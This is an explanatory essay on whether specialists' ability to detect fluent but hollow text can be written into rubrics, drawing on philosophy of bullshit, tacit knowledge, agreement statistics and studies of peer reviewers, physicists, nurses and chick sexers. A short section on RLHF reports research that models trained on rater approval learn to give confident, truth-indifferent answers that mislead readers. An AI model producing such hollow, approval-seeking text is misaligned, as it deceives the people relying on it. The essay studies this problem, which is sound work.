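# Can Experts' Skill at Spotting Hollow Text Be Turned into Evaluation Rubrics?

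## What hollow text, tacit knowledge and rubrics are

Hollow text is writing that sounds fluent and confident but lacks the knowledge, reasoning or evidence it appears to offer. Specialists often sense it in their own field but often cannot explain how. Researchers have tried to turn this kind of skill into written guides, rubrics (lists of criteria, often with points attached) or classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) that other people or computers can use.

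Suppose a trainee doctor asks two colleagues why she must check a patient's potassium before giving insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. One writes: "Insulin pushes potassium from the blood into the cells. These patients have usually lost a lot of it in their urine, but the blood level can look normal because potassium has leaked out of the cells. If the level is already low, insulin can lower it enough to disturb the heart rhythm, so we replace potassium first." The other writes: "Potassium is a central consideration in ketoacidosis. Insulin and fluids interact with the patient's electrolytes in complex ways, and levels can shift during treatment. Checking beforehand gives you a reliable baseline and supports safe, individualised care."

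The reply about baselines contains no errors, but a specialist would notice that it leaves out which way potassium moves. Every sentence would still be true if "sodium" replaced "potassium", and the trainee would not know what to do with a low result.

### False, empty, AI-written, disliked

Studies of bad text often conflate four properties: whether the text is false, whether it is empty (little in it answers the question), whether an AI system wrote it, and whether readers dislike it.

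Being hollow is different from being false, AI-generated or disliked. The hollow potassium reply is true, whereas "insulin pushes potassium out of the cells" is specific but wrong. Some existing classifications keep emptiness separate from factual problems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists empty rhetoric and unverified claims as different types, and *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) labels factuality and information density separately. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI system, but Shaib and colleagues point out that people also see slop in human writing, and that plenty of AI-generated text doesn't seem like slop to them. A tired doctor could have written the hollow reply. A reader may also enjoy that reply and resent the useful one for its bluntness.

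A researcher would also check each of the four differently. To find out whether a text is false, they could, at least in principle, compare it with the facts. They could look up who produced it in a record, and ask readers whether they like it. No such outside record shows whether a text is empty. Judging that takes someone who knows what a full answer would contain, which is why researchers bring in specialists.

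No experiment described below measures all four. Whether a machine wrote a news article has a definite right answer, but readers can guess it perfectly without judging whether the article has substance. Physicians' scores for health answers may mix accuracy, completeness and tone.

### Bullshit as indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar must think he knows the truth, because he means to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether his claims are true and says whatever suits his purpose. Frankfurt called this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who speaks of his country's divinely guided founders because he wants the crowd to think him a patriot, not because he wants to deceive anyone about American history.

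Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compared it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still a counterfeit because of how it was made. He also thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever people have to speak on subjects they don't know enough about, and he considered it closer to bluffing than to lying. In the cases below, bluffing means producing hollow text when an honest answer would reveal a gap in knowledge or work.

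Frankfurt defined bullshit by the speaker's state of mind, which readers can't observe from the text alone. In a reply, *Deeper into Bullshit*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen defined it by features of the text instead, so bullshit remains bullshit even when an honest person believes it and repeats it. Cohen was most interested in "unclarifiable" writing, which can't be made clear without becoming something nobody would recognise as a version of the original. He also counted arguments with gross defects of logic or evidence, and speculation that can't be checked. Frankfurt objected that Cohen had declined to define "clear", according to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025). The objection has some force, since a difficult and original text can look unclarifiable until scholars work it out.

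Cohen did offer one practical test, which he credited to Arthur J. Brown: add or remove a "not" and see whether the statement becomes any less plausible. If it doesn't, the reader has not understood it as claiming anything. The test works well on the sentences that Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took from websites that string buzzwords together at random. One was "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which is no less plausible with a "not" added. About 280 undergraduates rated ten such sentences for profundity on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. The paper defines this kind of bullshit as something that implies but does not contain adequate meaning or truth. The grammar leads readers to expect a meaning, so the same words in scrambled order would be mere nonsense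 rather than bullshit.

The same test misses the hollow potassium reply. The negated sentence, "Potassium is not a central consideration in ketoacidosis", is plainly wrong, so the original has some content. Cohen meant his test only as a sufficient condition of unclarity, and the reply is clear. Its fault is an omission that only a reader who knows the missing part can see. Hollowness in this sense is a property of the text, like Cohen's bullshit, while bluffing is closer to Frankfurt's idea, which concerns the speaker's state of mind. This distinction is useful for language models because a reader can judge a model's answer hollow without first deciding whether the model has a state of mind.

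### Knowing more than one can tell

The reader who spots the omission may still be unable to say what gave it away. Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the classic account of such skill in *Tacit Knowing* and summed it up by saying that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, or even with an entirely wrong idea of how. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentioned a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness would assemble a likeness, but the composite served only as one clue among others. He also gave the example of medical diagnosis, where students read the symptoms in a textbook but learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, under a teacher.

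His explanation is that a skilled person attends to a whole (the face, the disease) while relying on many particulars that she does not attend to in themselves. When she switches her attention to the particulars, the skill falters, much as the word "table" loses its meaning after twenty careful repetitions. Similarly, a specialist who reads an answer presumably attends to the answer as a whole, and a missing quantity or a slightly misused term contributes to her verdict without her listing it.

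At least some tacit knowledge can become explicit. Polanyi saw some use in analysis, since motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and this can help in training. He also cited experiments in which people learned to anticipate an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when questioned. In related work, some subjects did notice the cues and deliberately avoided the shocks.

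But Polanyi held that the analysis is always incomplete. Nobody acquires a skill by learning its fragments alone, and every definition of things in the world ultimately relies on pointing at examples, which leaves a gap for the learner to bridge. Rubrics have this gap too. Someone applying the criterion "Explains the mechanism" to the potassium question still has to tell a mechanism from a sentence about electrolytes interacting in complex ways. Polanyi's argument doesn't establish how much of a skill a written guide leaves out. It could be a little for some skills and nearly everything for others, so finding out requires experiments.

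### From judgement to rubric

Each case below tests part of the same process. An expert judges texts, patients or other items. A researcher works out how the expert judges them, by questioning the expert or analysing the expert's decisions. The researcher then writes the findings down as a guide, a rubric or a codebook (a set of defined labels that raters attach to passages), or trains a classifier on the expert's labels. Finally, someone else applies the resulting tool to new texts.

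Turning an expert's skill into a rubric can go wrong at every step. The expert may be confident and mistaken. The reasons she gives may not be the ones she acts on, like those of the cyclist with a false theory of cycling, and a guide built on them will then teach the false theory. Analysing her decisions avoids this problem because the researcher looks at what she did. But if all the hollow texts in the sample happen to be long, a classifier may learn to flag long texts. A guide that works for its author may also fail for a novice, or on texts from a newer model that lack the old giveaways.

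A convincing test therefore needs new texts, new raters and some comparison with the expert. Many studies cover only part of this. A study may show only that experts agree with one another, or that a rubric yields consistent scores but not that those scores match the experts' judgments.

### Error rates and agreement

When the right answers are known, two rates measure a reader's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of target items, here hollow texts, that the reader flags. The false positive rate is the share of other items that the reader flags. Medical papers usually report sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.

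Neither rate means much alone, because a reader who flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Even the two together can mislead if hollow texts are scarce. Suppose 20 of 100 texts are hollow, and a reader flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Her rates are 80% and 10%, and two-thirds of her flags are right. If only 20 of 1,000 texts were hollow, at the same rates she would flag 16 hollow texts and 98 sound ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

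Often nobody has an answer key, and researchers ask instead how far independent raters agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since two raters can share a mistake. It also needs a correction for chance. Suppose raters A and B each flag 36 of 100 texts as hollow, with 13 flags in common:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 13 | 23 | 36 |
| A does not flag | 23 | 41 | 64 |
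| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

They agree on 13 + 41 = 54 texts, about as many as they would by chance. Two people who each flagged 36 of the 100 texts at random would be expected to both flag about 13 (0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.13) and both leave about 41 unflagged (0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41), for a total of about 54.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, expresses this as a single number. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, give the formula as κ = (a − e) / (1 − e), where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the raters judged independently, each at their own rate of flagging. Here a is 0.54 and e is 0.5392, so kappa is 0.0008 / 0.4608, or about 0.002. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. The figure of 36 is taken from Shaib and colleagues, whose annotators labelled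 36% of articles as slop on average.

When a label is very rare or very common, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%, so a few disagreements can lower kappa to zero or below even though the raters agree on almost every item. Researchers then often report AC1, a coefficient from *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008). AC1 treats only some of the ratings as guesses, so it subtracts less for chance when a label is rare. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of personality disorders, two clinicians agreed on whether a patient had a particular disorder in nine of ten cases, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89.

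However, Vach and Gerke show that AC1 can be positive even when the raters' judgements are unrelated. Its chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two raters flag. In the 36-flag example, AC1 is about 0.15, although the overlap is what chance would produce. Vach and Gerke also describe two raters who each flag 90% of items and disagree as often as those totals allow. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. So the labels that researchers attach to kappa values, such as "moderate" or "substantial", do not carry over to AC1, and it is safest to read the two side by side.

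### Models as judges, and judgements as training signals

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts in place of a human rater, with or without a rubric in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that get high ratings from people or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict people's ratings. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the usual version, in which developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs, and then adjust the fine-tuned model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

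If raters cannot tell the two potassium replies apart, or prefer the smoother one, the reward model learns to score them as the raters did, and the trained model shifts accordingly. DeVilling argues that this happens routinely, because raters favour confident and complete answers over admissions of ignorance, and that the result fits Frankfurt's description even if no one intends it. The paper relies on argument and other people's findings. Others have tried to measure the effect. *Machine Bullshit* scores a model's indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index", and other experiments have tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for readers to catch.

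## How much specialists and lay readers catch: three experiments

Turning specialists' skill into a rubric makes sense only if they have that skill. Researchers tested this in several ways before language models could write fluent text. The psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of human behaviour and asked lay readers, students and experts to rate them. A team led from the BMJ, a medical journal, planted errors in papers and sent them to the journal's reviewers. The sociologist Harry Collins answered technical questions about gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space-time, to see whether physicists could tell his answers from another physicist's.

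Only Weisberg's bad explanations were fully hollow, because they explained nothing. The BMJ's papers described real research with faults added, and Collins knew a great deal about gravitational waves.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave readers short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who knew a fact overestimated how many others knew it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves, only restated the finding. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.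 *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that such additions were irrelevant, mainly because they translated what the description had already said into neuroscience terms.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* summarizes the design, in which good and bad explanations appeared both with and without neuroscience. The researchers could therefore see whether readers told good explanations from bad ones, and whether the neuroscience made that harder.

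The 81 novices did tell good explanations from bad ones. Adding neuroscience made little difference to their ratings of good explanations, but it raised their average rating of the bad, circular ones from −0.73 (mildly unsatisfying) to 0.16 (just about acceptable) on a scale from −3 to +3. Weisberg and colleagues also tested 22 students on an introductory cognitive neuroscience course, who favoured the versions with neuroscience too, and still did at the end of the course. The 48 neuroscience experts did not rate bad explanations higher when neuroscience was added, and they rated good explanations lower.

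So the experts marked down a sentence that a lay reader would probably think harmless. They probably did so because they could see it added nothing to the explanation, though general impatience with loose talk about the brain would produce the same ratings.

Later experiments confirmed the effect on lay readers and students but changed the explanation of what causes it. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of good explanations as well as circular ones. Adding brain scan pictures to the neuroscience text made no further difference. Many people had assumed that the pictures were what persuaded readers, and had cited Weisberg's study in support. Farah and Hook point out in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* that the study did not test pictures, and they found little evidence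 elsewhere that brain images have any unusual influence.

Length was another possible cause, since adding neuroscience makes an explanation longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and two colleagues asked 322 people to rate explanations and found that both longer explanations and those with neuroscience were more satisfying. *Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises further experiments from the same group, in which readers compared a good explanation directly with a bad one. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without technical vocabulary.

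Readers like other empty features besides neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences* cites earlier research showing that people prefer explanations that are longer, cite more causes, or label the phenomenon without saying anything more about it. The hollow reply about potassium in the previous section has at least one of these features, since "complex" interactions suggest many causes. Readers without specialist knowledge have little else to judge by, and they later had similar trouble recognising AI-written articles.

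### Planted errors in medical papers

Peer reviewers check research as part of their work, so one might expect them to catch more than readers who rate a paragraph for satisfaction. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested 609 BMJ reviewers in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. The team took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. All three trials concerned ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that no reviewer would be far outside their field. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study.

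In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors planted in the first paper they reviewed, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Random assignment defines this kind of trial, so they may have looked there first. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned the flaw, compared with under 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

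These counts could understate what the reviewers saw. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in an earlier BMJ test, in which none of 300 reviewers found more than five of eight planted errors. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but nobody accepted. In her view, the BMJ treated reviewing as spotting errors, when it is really a matter of interpretation and judgement.

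Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. But if that were the main reason for the low counts, reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and so had no such reason to stop, should have listed more errors than those who did, and they listed fewer.

Greenhalgh's point does hold for the reviewers' verdicts, which were better than their lists of errors. About three-quarters of untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although they named only 2.13 of its nine major errors on average. Tacit knowledge might explain this, but so might the fact that two serious errors are reason enough to reject a paper. The trial also included no sound papers, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time.

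Reviewers also find fewer errors when they like the result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of the same trial report. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored its methods lower, although the methods were identical. Reviewers of the positive version could evidently have found more errors than they did.

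Even readers told to look for problems can miss most of them. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) used a published heart trial that contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that could not both be true. One table showed a measure of oxygen uptake going from 1,546 to 1,539 but listed the change as −29.3 instead of −7. The researchers told 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none.

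Experience helped only slightly. The correlation between a reader's number of publications and the number of discrepancies found was 0.13. Published researchers who spent at least the median time on the task still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. Half of the participants were medical students, which lowers the overall figure, but the median for everyone else was also zero. When Cole and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they had been doing, many said they were comparing the two groups of patients or looking for possible conclusions. Only 30% described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies. We would expect this from Polanyi's point about attending to the whole. Readers could find the error in the oxygen figures by subtraction, without medical knowledge, but most had no reason to do the subtraction.

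### Whether training passes on the skill

The BMJ trial was also an early test of whether written guidance can help people find faults better. After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues offered one group of reviewers a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. They posted the same material, including a CD-ROM, to a second group to study at home. A third group received no training.

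| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Study package | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, training helped reviewers find at most one extra error out of nine. On the third, the difference between trained and untrained reviewers was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for starting scores and multiple comparisons. The trained reviewers' averages rose slightly, which suggests they hadn't forgotten what they had learned, but the untrained group caught up, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to see. Trained reviewers still missed nearly two-thirds of the major errors. About four in five of them had expected their reviews to improve.

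Training had a clearer effect on verdicts. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. But the trial included no sound papers, so the results can't show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher.

Other training has done no better. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten randomised trials, concludes that training may bring little or no improvement, and rates most of the evidence as weak. Its estimate that reviewers find 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without comes from a single trial, probably the one in the BMJ's third paper, because the numbers match closely. The review also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the papers are.

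All this guidance was general or easy to ignore. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested a much more specific tool in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*. They recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a randomised trial. After a short online course, each assessed one manuscript using a tool based on CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting such trials. The tool split eight parts of the checklist into yes-or-no questions about whether the manuscript gave specific information. A ninth part asked whether the authors had switched their primary outcome, the main result they had registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with comments from the journals' own reviewers on the same manuscripts, and checked both against the judgement of two experienced systematic reviewers.

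The novices flagged 84% of the inadequately reported items and wrongly flagged 37% of the others. The journals' reviewers, who averaged 2.5 per manuscript, flagged 19% of the inadequately reported items and 20% of the others, so whether they raised a concern about an item was almost unrelated to whether the manuscript reported it properly. However, nobody had asked the reviewers to go through these items, and they also had the rest of the paper to consider.

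The tool worked better for some items than for others. For trial registration, which a manuscript either gives or doesn't, novices flagged 89% of the inadequate reports and only 5% of the adequate ones. For harms to patients, they flagged 97% of the inadequate reports but also 92% of the adequate ones, so their answers barely distinguished the two. Deciding whether a paper has described harms well enough takes judgement, which the tool's questions did not give the novices. The tool also doesn't assess the quality of the trial itself, so a manuscript that fully described a biased method of randomisation could pass that part of the checklist.

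Chauvin's is still the most encouraging result here for rubric writers. Novices with a list of what a paper had to contain noticed omissions that experienced reviewers usually did not mention. The BMJ's lessons in critical appraisal left readers to work out much more for themselves than the list did.

### The sociologist and the physicists

Collins began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists. He could not do the calculations, help build the detectors or contribute to papers, but he could discuss the physics over lunch and, he thought, make reasonable technical judgements. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's talk without the ability to do its work. He calls the ability to do the work contributory expertise. Physics World's *Spot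 the physicist* likens interactional expertise to speaking the language of a way of life that one cannot fully share.

Collins tests for it with an imitation game, in which people from outside a group answer questions as if they belonged to it. In one version, blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins thinks this is because blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, while few sighted people have spent much time hearing blind people talk.

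Collins then took the test himself, as he recounts in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

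In 2015, Collins worried that his knowledge had gone out of date and arranged a larger test. A physicist at Cardiff University wrote eight new questions, such as whether it would be possible to separate two signals that arrive one second apart. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups of markers gave each answer between one and four points without knowing who had written it, so the maximum score was 32. Collins later added two markers from other branches of physics.

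| Who wrote the answers | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 other physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
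| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational-wave physicists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six points above the astronomers, so they could recognise weak answers even from well-informed scientists. The two social scientists unconnected to the project gave everyone about the same score. Of the two markers from other branches of physics, one ranked the specialists clearly first (25, against 18 or 19 for everyone else), while the other's marks were close to random. A doctorate in physics does not seem to be enough to judge these answers well. This matters when choosing experts to judge hollow text, because a specialist in a neighbouring field may notice little more than a lay reader does.

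The numbers are very small, and Collins designed the test, took it and marked it. The two social scientists who knew his work separated the groups fairly well, even though their own answers scored only 17. Recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one, but two markers are too few to show that.

It is also debatable whether Collins fooled anyone. He insists that the test was no hoax and that his answers showed real understanding. If so, the physicists were right to give them high marks. They failed to detect that he couldn't do physics, but that is a fact about the author more than a fault in the text. The questions required explanations in words, and he would presumably have failed at once on one that required a calculation. This matters to readers who rely on the author to have done some work behind the text, because fluent answers to questions of this kind are weak evidence that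 the author could carry out the analysis they describe.

### Detection by missing content

A simple explanation fits most of these results. Specialists know roughly what a real answer must contain, so they can compare the text with that and notice when something is missing, such as the direction in which potassium moves, or when a sentence adds nothing.

Most of this is inference, because the experiments recorded ratings, verdicts and lists of errors but not the steps that led to them. The most direct evidence is a mistake Collins made and then investigated. One of the 2015 questions asked what noise a future detector would avoid by going underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape changes in the air's gravitational pull as wind alters its density. The physicists' answers did not fit this, so he concluded they were all wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that physicists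 in the field had changed their minds over the previous ten years. The effect of the air had turned out to be small, and tiny seismic ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. He had compared the answers with his idea of a correct one, as the account predicts, but his idea was out of date.

The other evidence is less direct. Weisberg's experts behaved as though they were checking what each sentence added. Chauvin's results with novices show that comparing a text with a list of required content can work, but not that specialists do this unprompted. The journals' reviewers apparently did not make this comparison, at least for those items.

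If the account is right, it also explains much of what specialists miss. A false number in a table leaves no gap, so someone has to check it, and specialists reading for the overall argument mostly don't. Text by a writer who has learned what specialists expect to read has no obvious gap either. Collins learned this over decades of conversation, but a language model can learn it in training. Later experiments found that models trained on readers' approval can mislead those readers.

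Specialists also use information that is not in the text. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber, whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had been controversial since the early 1970s, published a paper linking his old signals to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked scientists in the field about it, he found that only he had read it. The others had dismissed it because Weber had lost his credibility. Collins writes that to an outsider the paper looks like a possible Nobel-winning contribution, and in 2015 it still passed the automated screening of a physics preprint server. He uses the term "domain-specific discrimination" for the non-technical knowledge that experts use to judge one another. He found this knowledge harder to recover than technical knowledge, because he could fill a technical gap with a few emails but needed years to learn whom to take seriously. A rubric that scores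 only the text cannot include it, and specialists who judge anonymous text cannot use it either.

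## Nurses and chick sexers: skills put into words

The checklist that helped Chauvin's novices already existed, so nobody had to draw it out of the journals' reviewers. In two older projects, researchers produced written guides to tasks that experts did well but could not fully explain. The experts were nurses who noticed infections in newborn babies and professionals who sorted day-old chicks by sex. Neither task involves reading, but a blood test can show whether a nurse was right, and a dissection can show whether a chick sexer was.

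### Nurses who noticed infections early

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked them how they could tell. At first the nurses could not explain it, according to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the Critical Decision Method, a way of interviewing experts about real incidents. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes the steps. The expert picks a difficult case and briefly describes it. She and the interviewer then build a timeline and go back over it to find the points where she made a judgement or decision. At each point, the interviewer asks what information she had. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, often asking what a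 less experienced person would have missed, because experts tend to leave out what they take for granted.

In one of the incidents, an experienced nurse was supervising a trainee when she walked past a baby who caught her eye. Its colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and the baby's heel was still bleeding several minutes after a blood test. The trainee said the baby seemed sleepy. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics right away. The trainee had also noticed the temperature falling, but had only turned up the heat in the incubator.

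The trainee had access to the same signs but did not put them together. Klein and colleagues stress that the experienced nurse did not reach her judgment by adding up symptoms until they passed some threshold. She was worried from the first glance, and the later signs fitted what she knew of how sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) develops in babies. A rubric that awards a point for each sign might still reach the right verdict, but it would do so by the kind of addition she did not use.

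The project's interviews with 19 nurses produced a range of cues and patterns. Kahneman and Klein report that some were not yet in the nursing or medical literature and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, then wrote a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely. We can't tell from its popularity whether nurses who took it caught infections sooner.

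### What a list of cues leaves out

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes the results of similar interviews in more detail. Militello interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals about necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. She asked each nurse to describe a case they had correctly suspected, then a false alarm, then a case they had missed or mistaken for something else.

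Militello divided the incidents into 117 stretches, each starting when the nurse's view of the situation changed, and coded what the nurse had noticed, how worried she was and what she did. Two raters coded 24 of the stretches independently. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.81 for the cues and 0.82 for the level of concern, but only 0.50 for the nurse's actions. So the raters largely agreed on which cues the nurses had described, though this can't show that the nurses had relied on them.

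Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones, and concentrated on the abdomen. Militello's framework sorts the signs by stage and gives rough rules for combining them:

| What the nurse finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and looks for further signs |
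| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity | Usually alerts a doctor or senior nurse, so that feeding can stop |
| Any late bowel sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen | Calls the doctor immediately |

A new nurse could learn a good deal from this framework. But one of its signs of infection is "look of the baby", and judging that is more or less the skill the interviews were meant to explain. This is Polanyi's gap again. A novice can learn from the list that the baby's look matters, but she still has to learn at the cotside which look is worrying.

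The framework also has no error rates. Militello notes that all the early signs are likely to appear at some point during any baby's stay, while the disease affects 1% to 7.7% of babies admitted. Even a fairly accurate rule could therefore produce mostly false alarms. Checking this would require records of healthy babies as well as nurses' memories of sick ones.

Militello also found, surprisingly, few differences between 14 nurses with long experience, whom their managers had nominated as experts, and five who had worked in intensive care for one to three years. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies. The interviews may instead have recovered what most competent nurses know and missed what distinguished the best ones.

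Later work also suggests that this kind of interview can improve practice. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, a review of her own research, Militello (2026) describes a programme that trained paediatricians at a children's hospital to recognise sepsis. Her team used incidents from the interviews to design scenarios for a simulation centre, and she reports that the training improved recognition and patient outcomes. The trainees practised on whole cases, which is closer to Polanyi's bedside teaching than to a checklist.

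### Chick sexing on one page

Egg producers want to identify male chicks before paying to feed them, but features such as the comb only appear about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s, people in Japan discovered they could tell the sexes apart by a pinhead-sized bump, which sexers call the bead, inside the chick's rear opening. A professional can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that chick sexers say they often have no idea how they decide.

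Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the sexers were seeing. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference. He and Shiffrar took the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. Once they knew where to look, they could see a simple contrast in the bead, which bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. They sketched the shapes and showed them to Carlson, who agreed.

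Carlson pointed, and the researchers supplied the words. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check their work.

The resulting instruction sheet took about a minute to read. It first directed readers to two large lobes near the bottom of each picture, because the bead lies between the ends of these lobes or slightly above them. A male's bead would look round and full, like a watermelon, while a female's would look flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree.

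Biederman and Shiffrar tested the sheet on students and academic staff with no experience of chick sexing. These novices sorted the 18 pictures twice, in different orders, and those at one of the two universities read the sheet between the two rounds. Five professional sexers sorted the same pictures. Since half of the chicks were male, guessing would get about 50% right.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
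|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet in between | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This is better evidence than the scores alone that the sheet describes something the professionals use, because a different method that happened to work would probably have failed on different pictures.

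The photographs put the professionals at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't show that a minute's reading beats decades of practice. With a live chick, professionals can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. The pictures also came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. The novices also hadn't learned to handle a live chick, which takes considerable dexterity.

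Another weakness is that the researchers found the rule by studying Carlson's circles on the 18 pictures and then tested it on the same pictures. The novices were new to the task and were compared directly with experts, but nobody tried the sheet on new birds.

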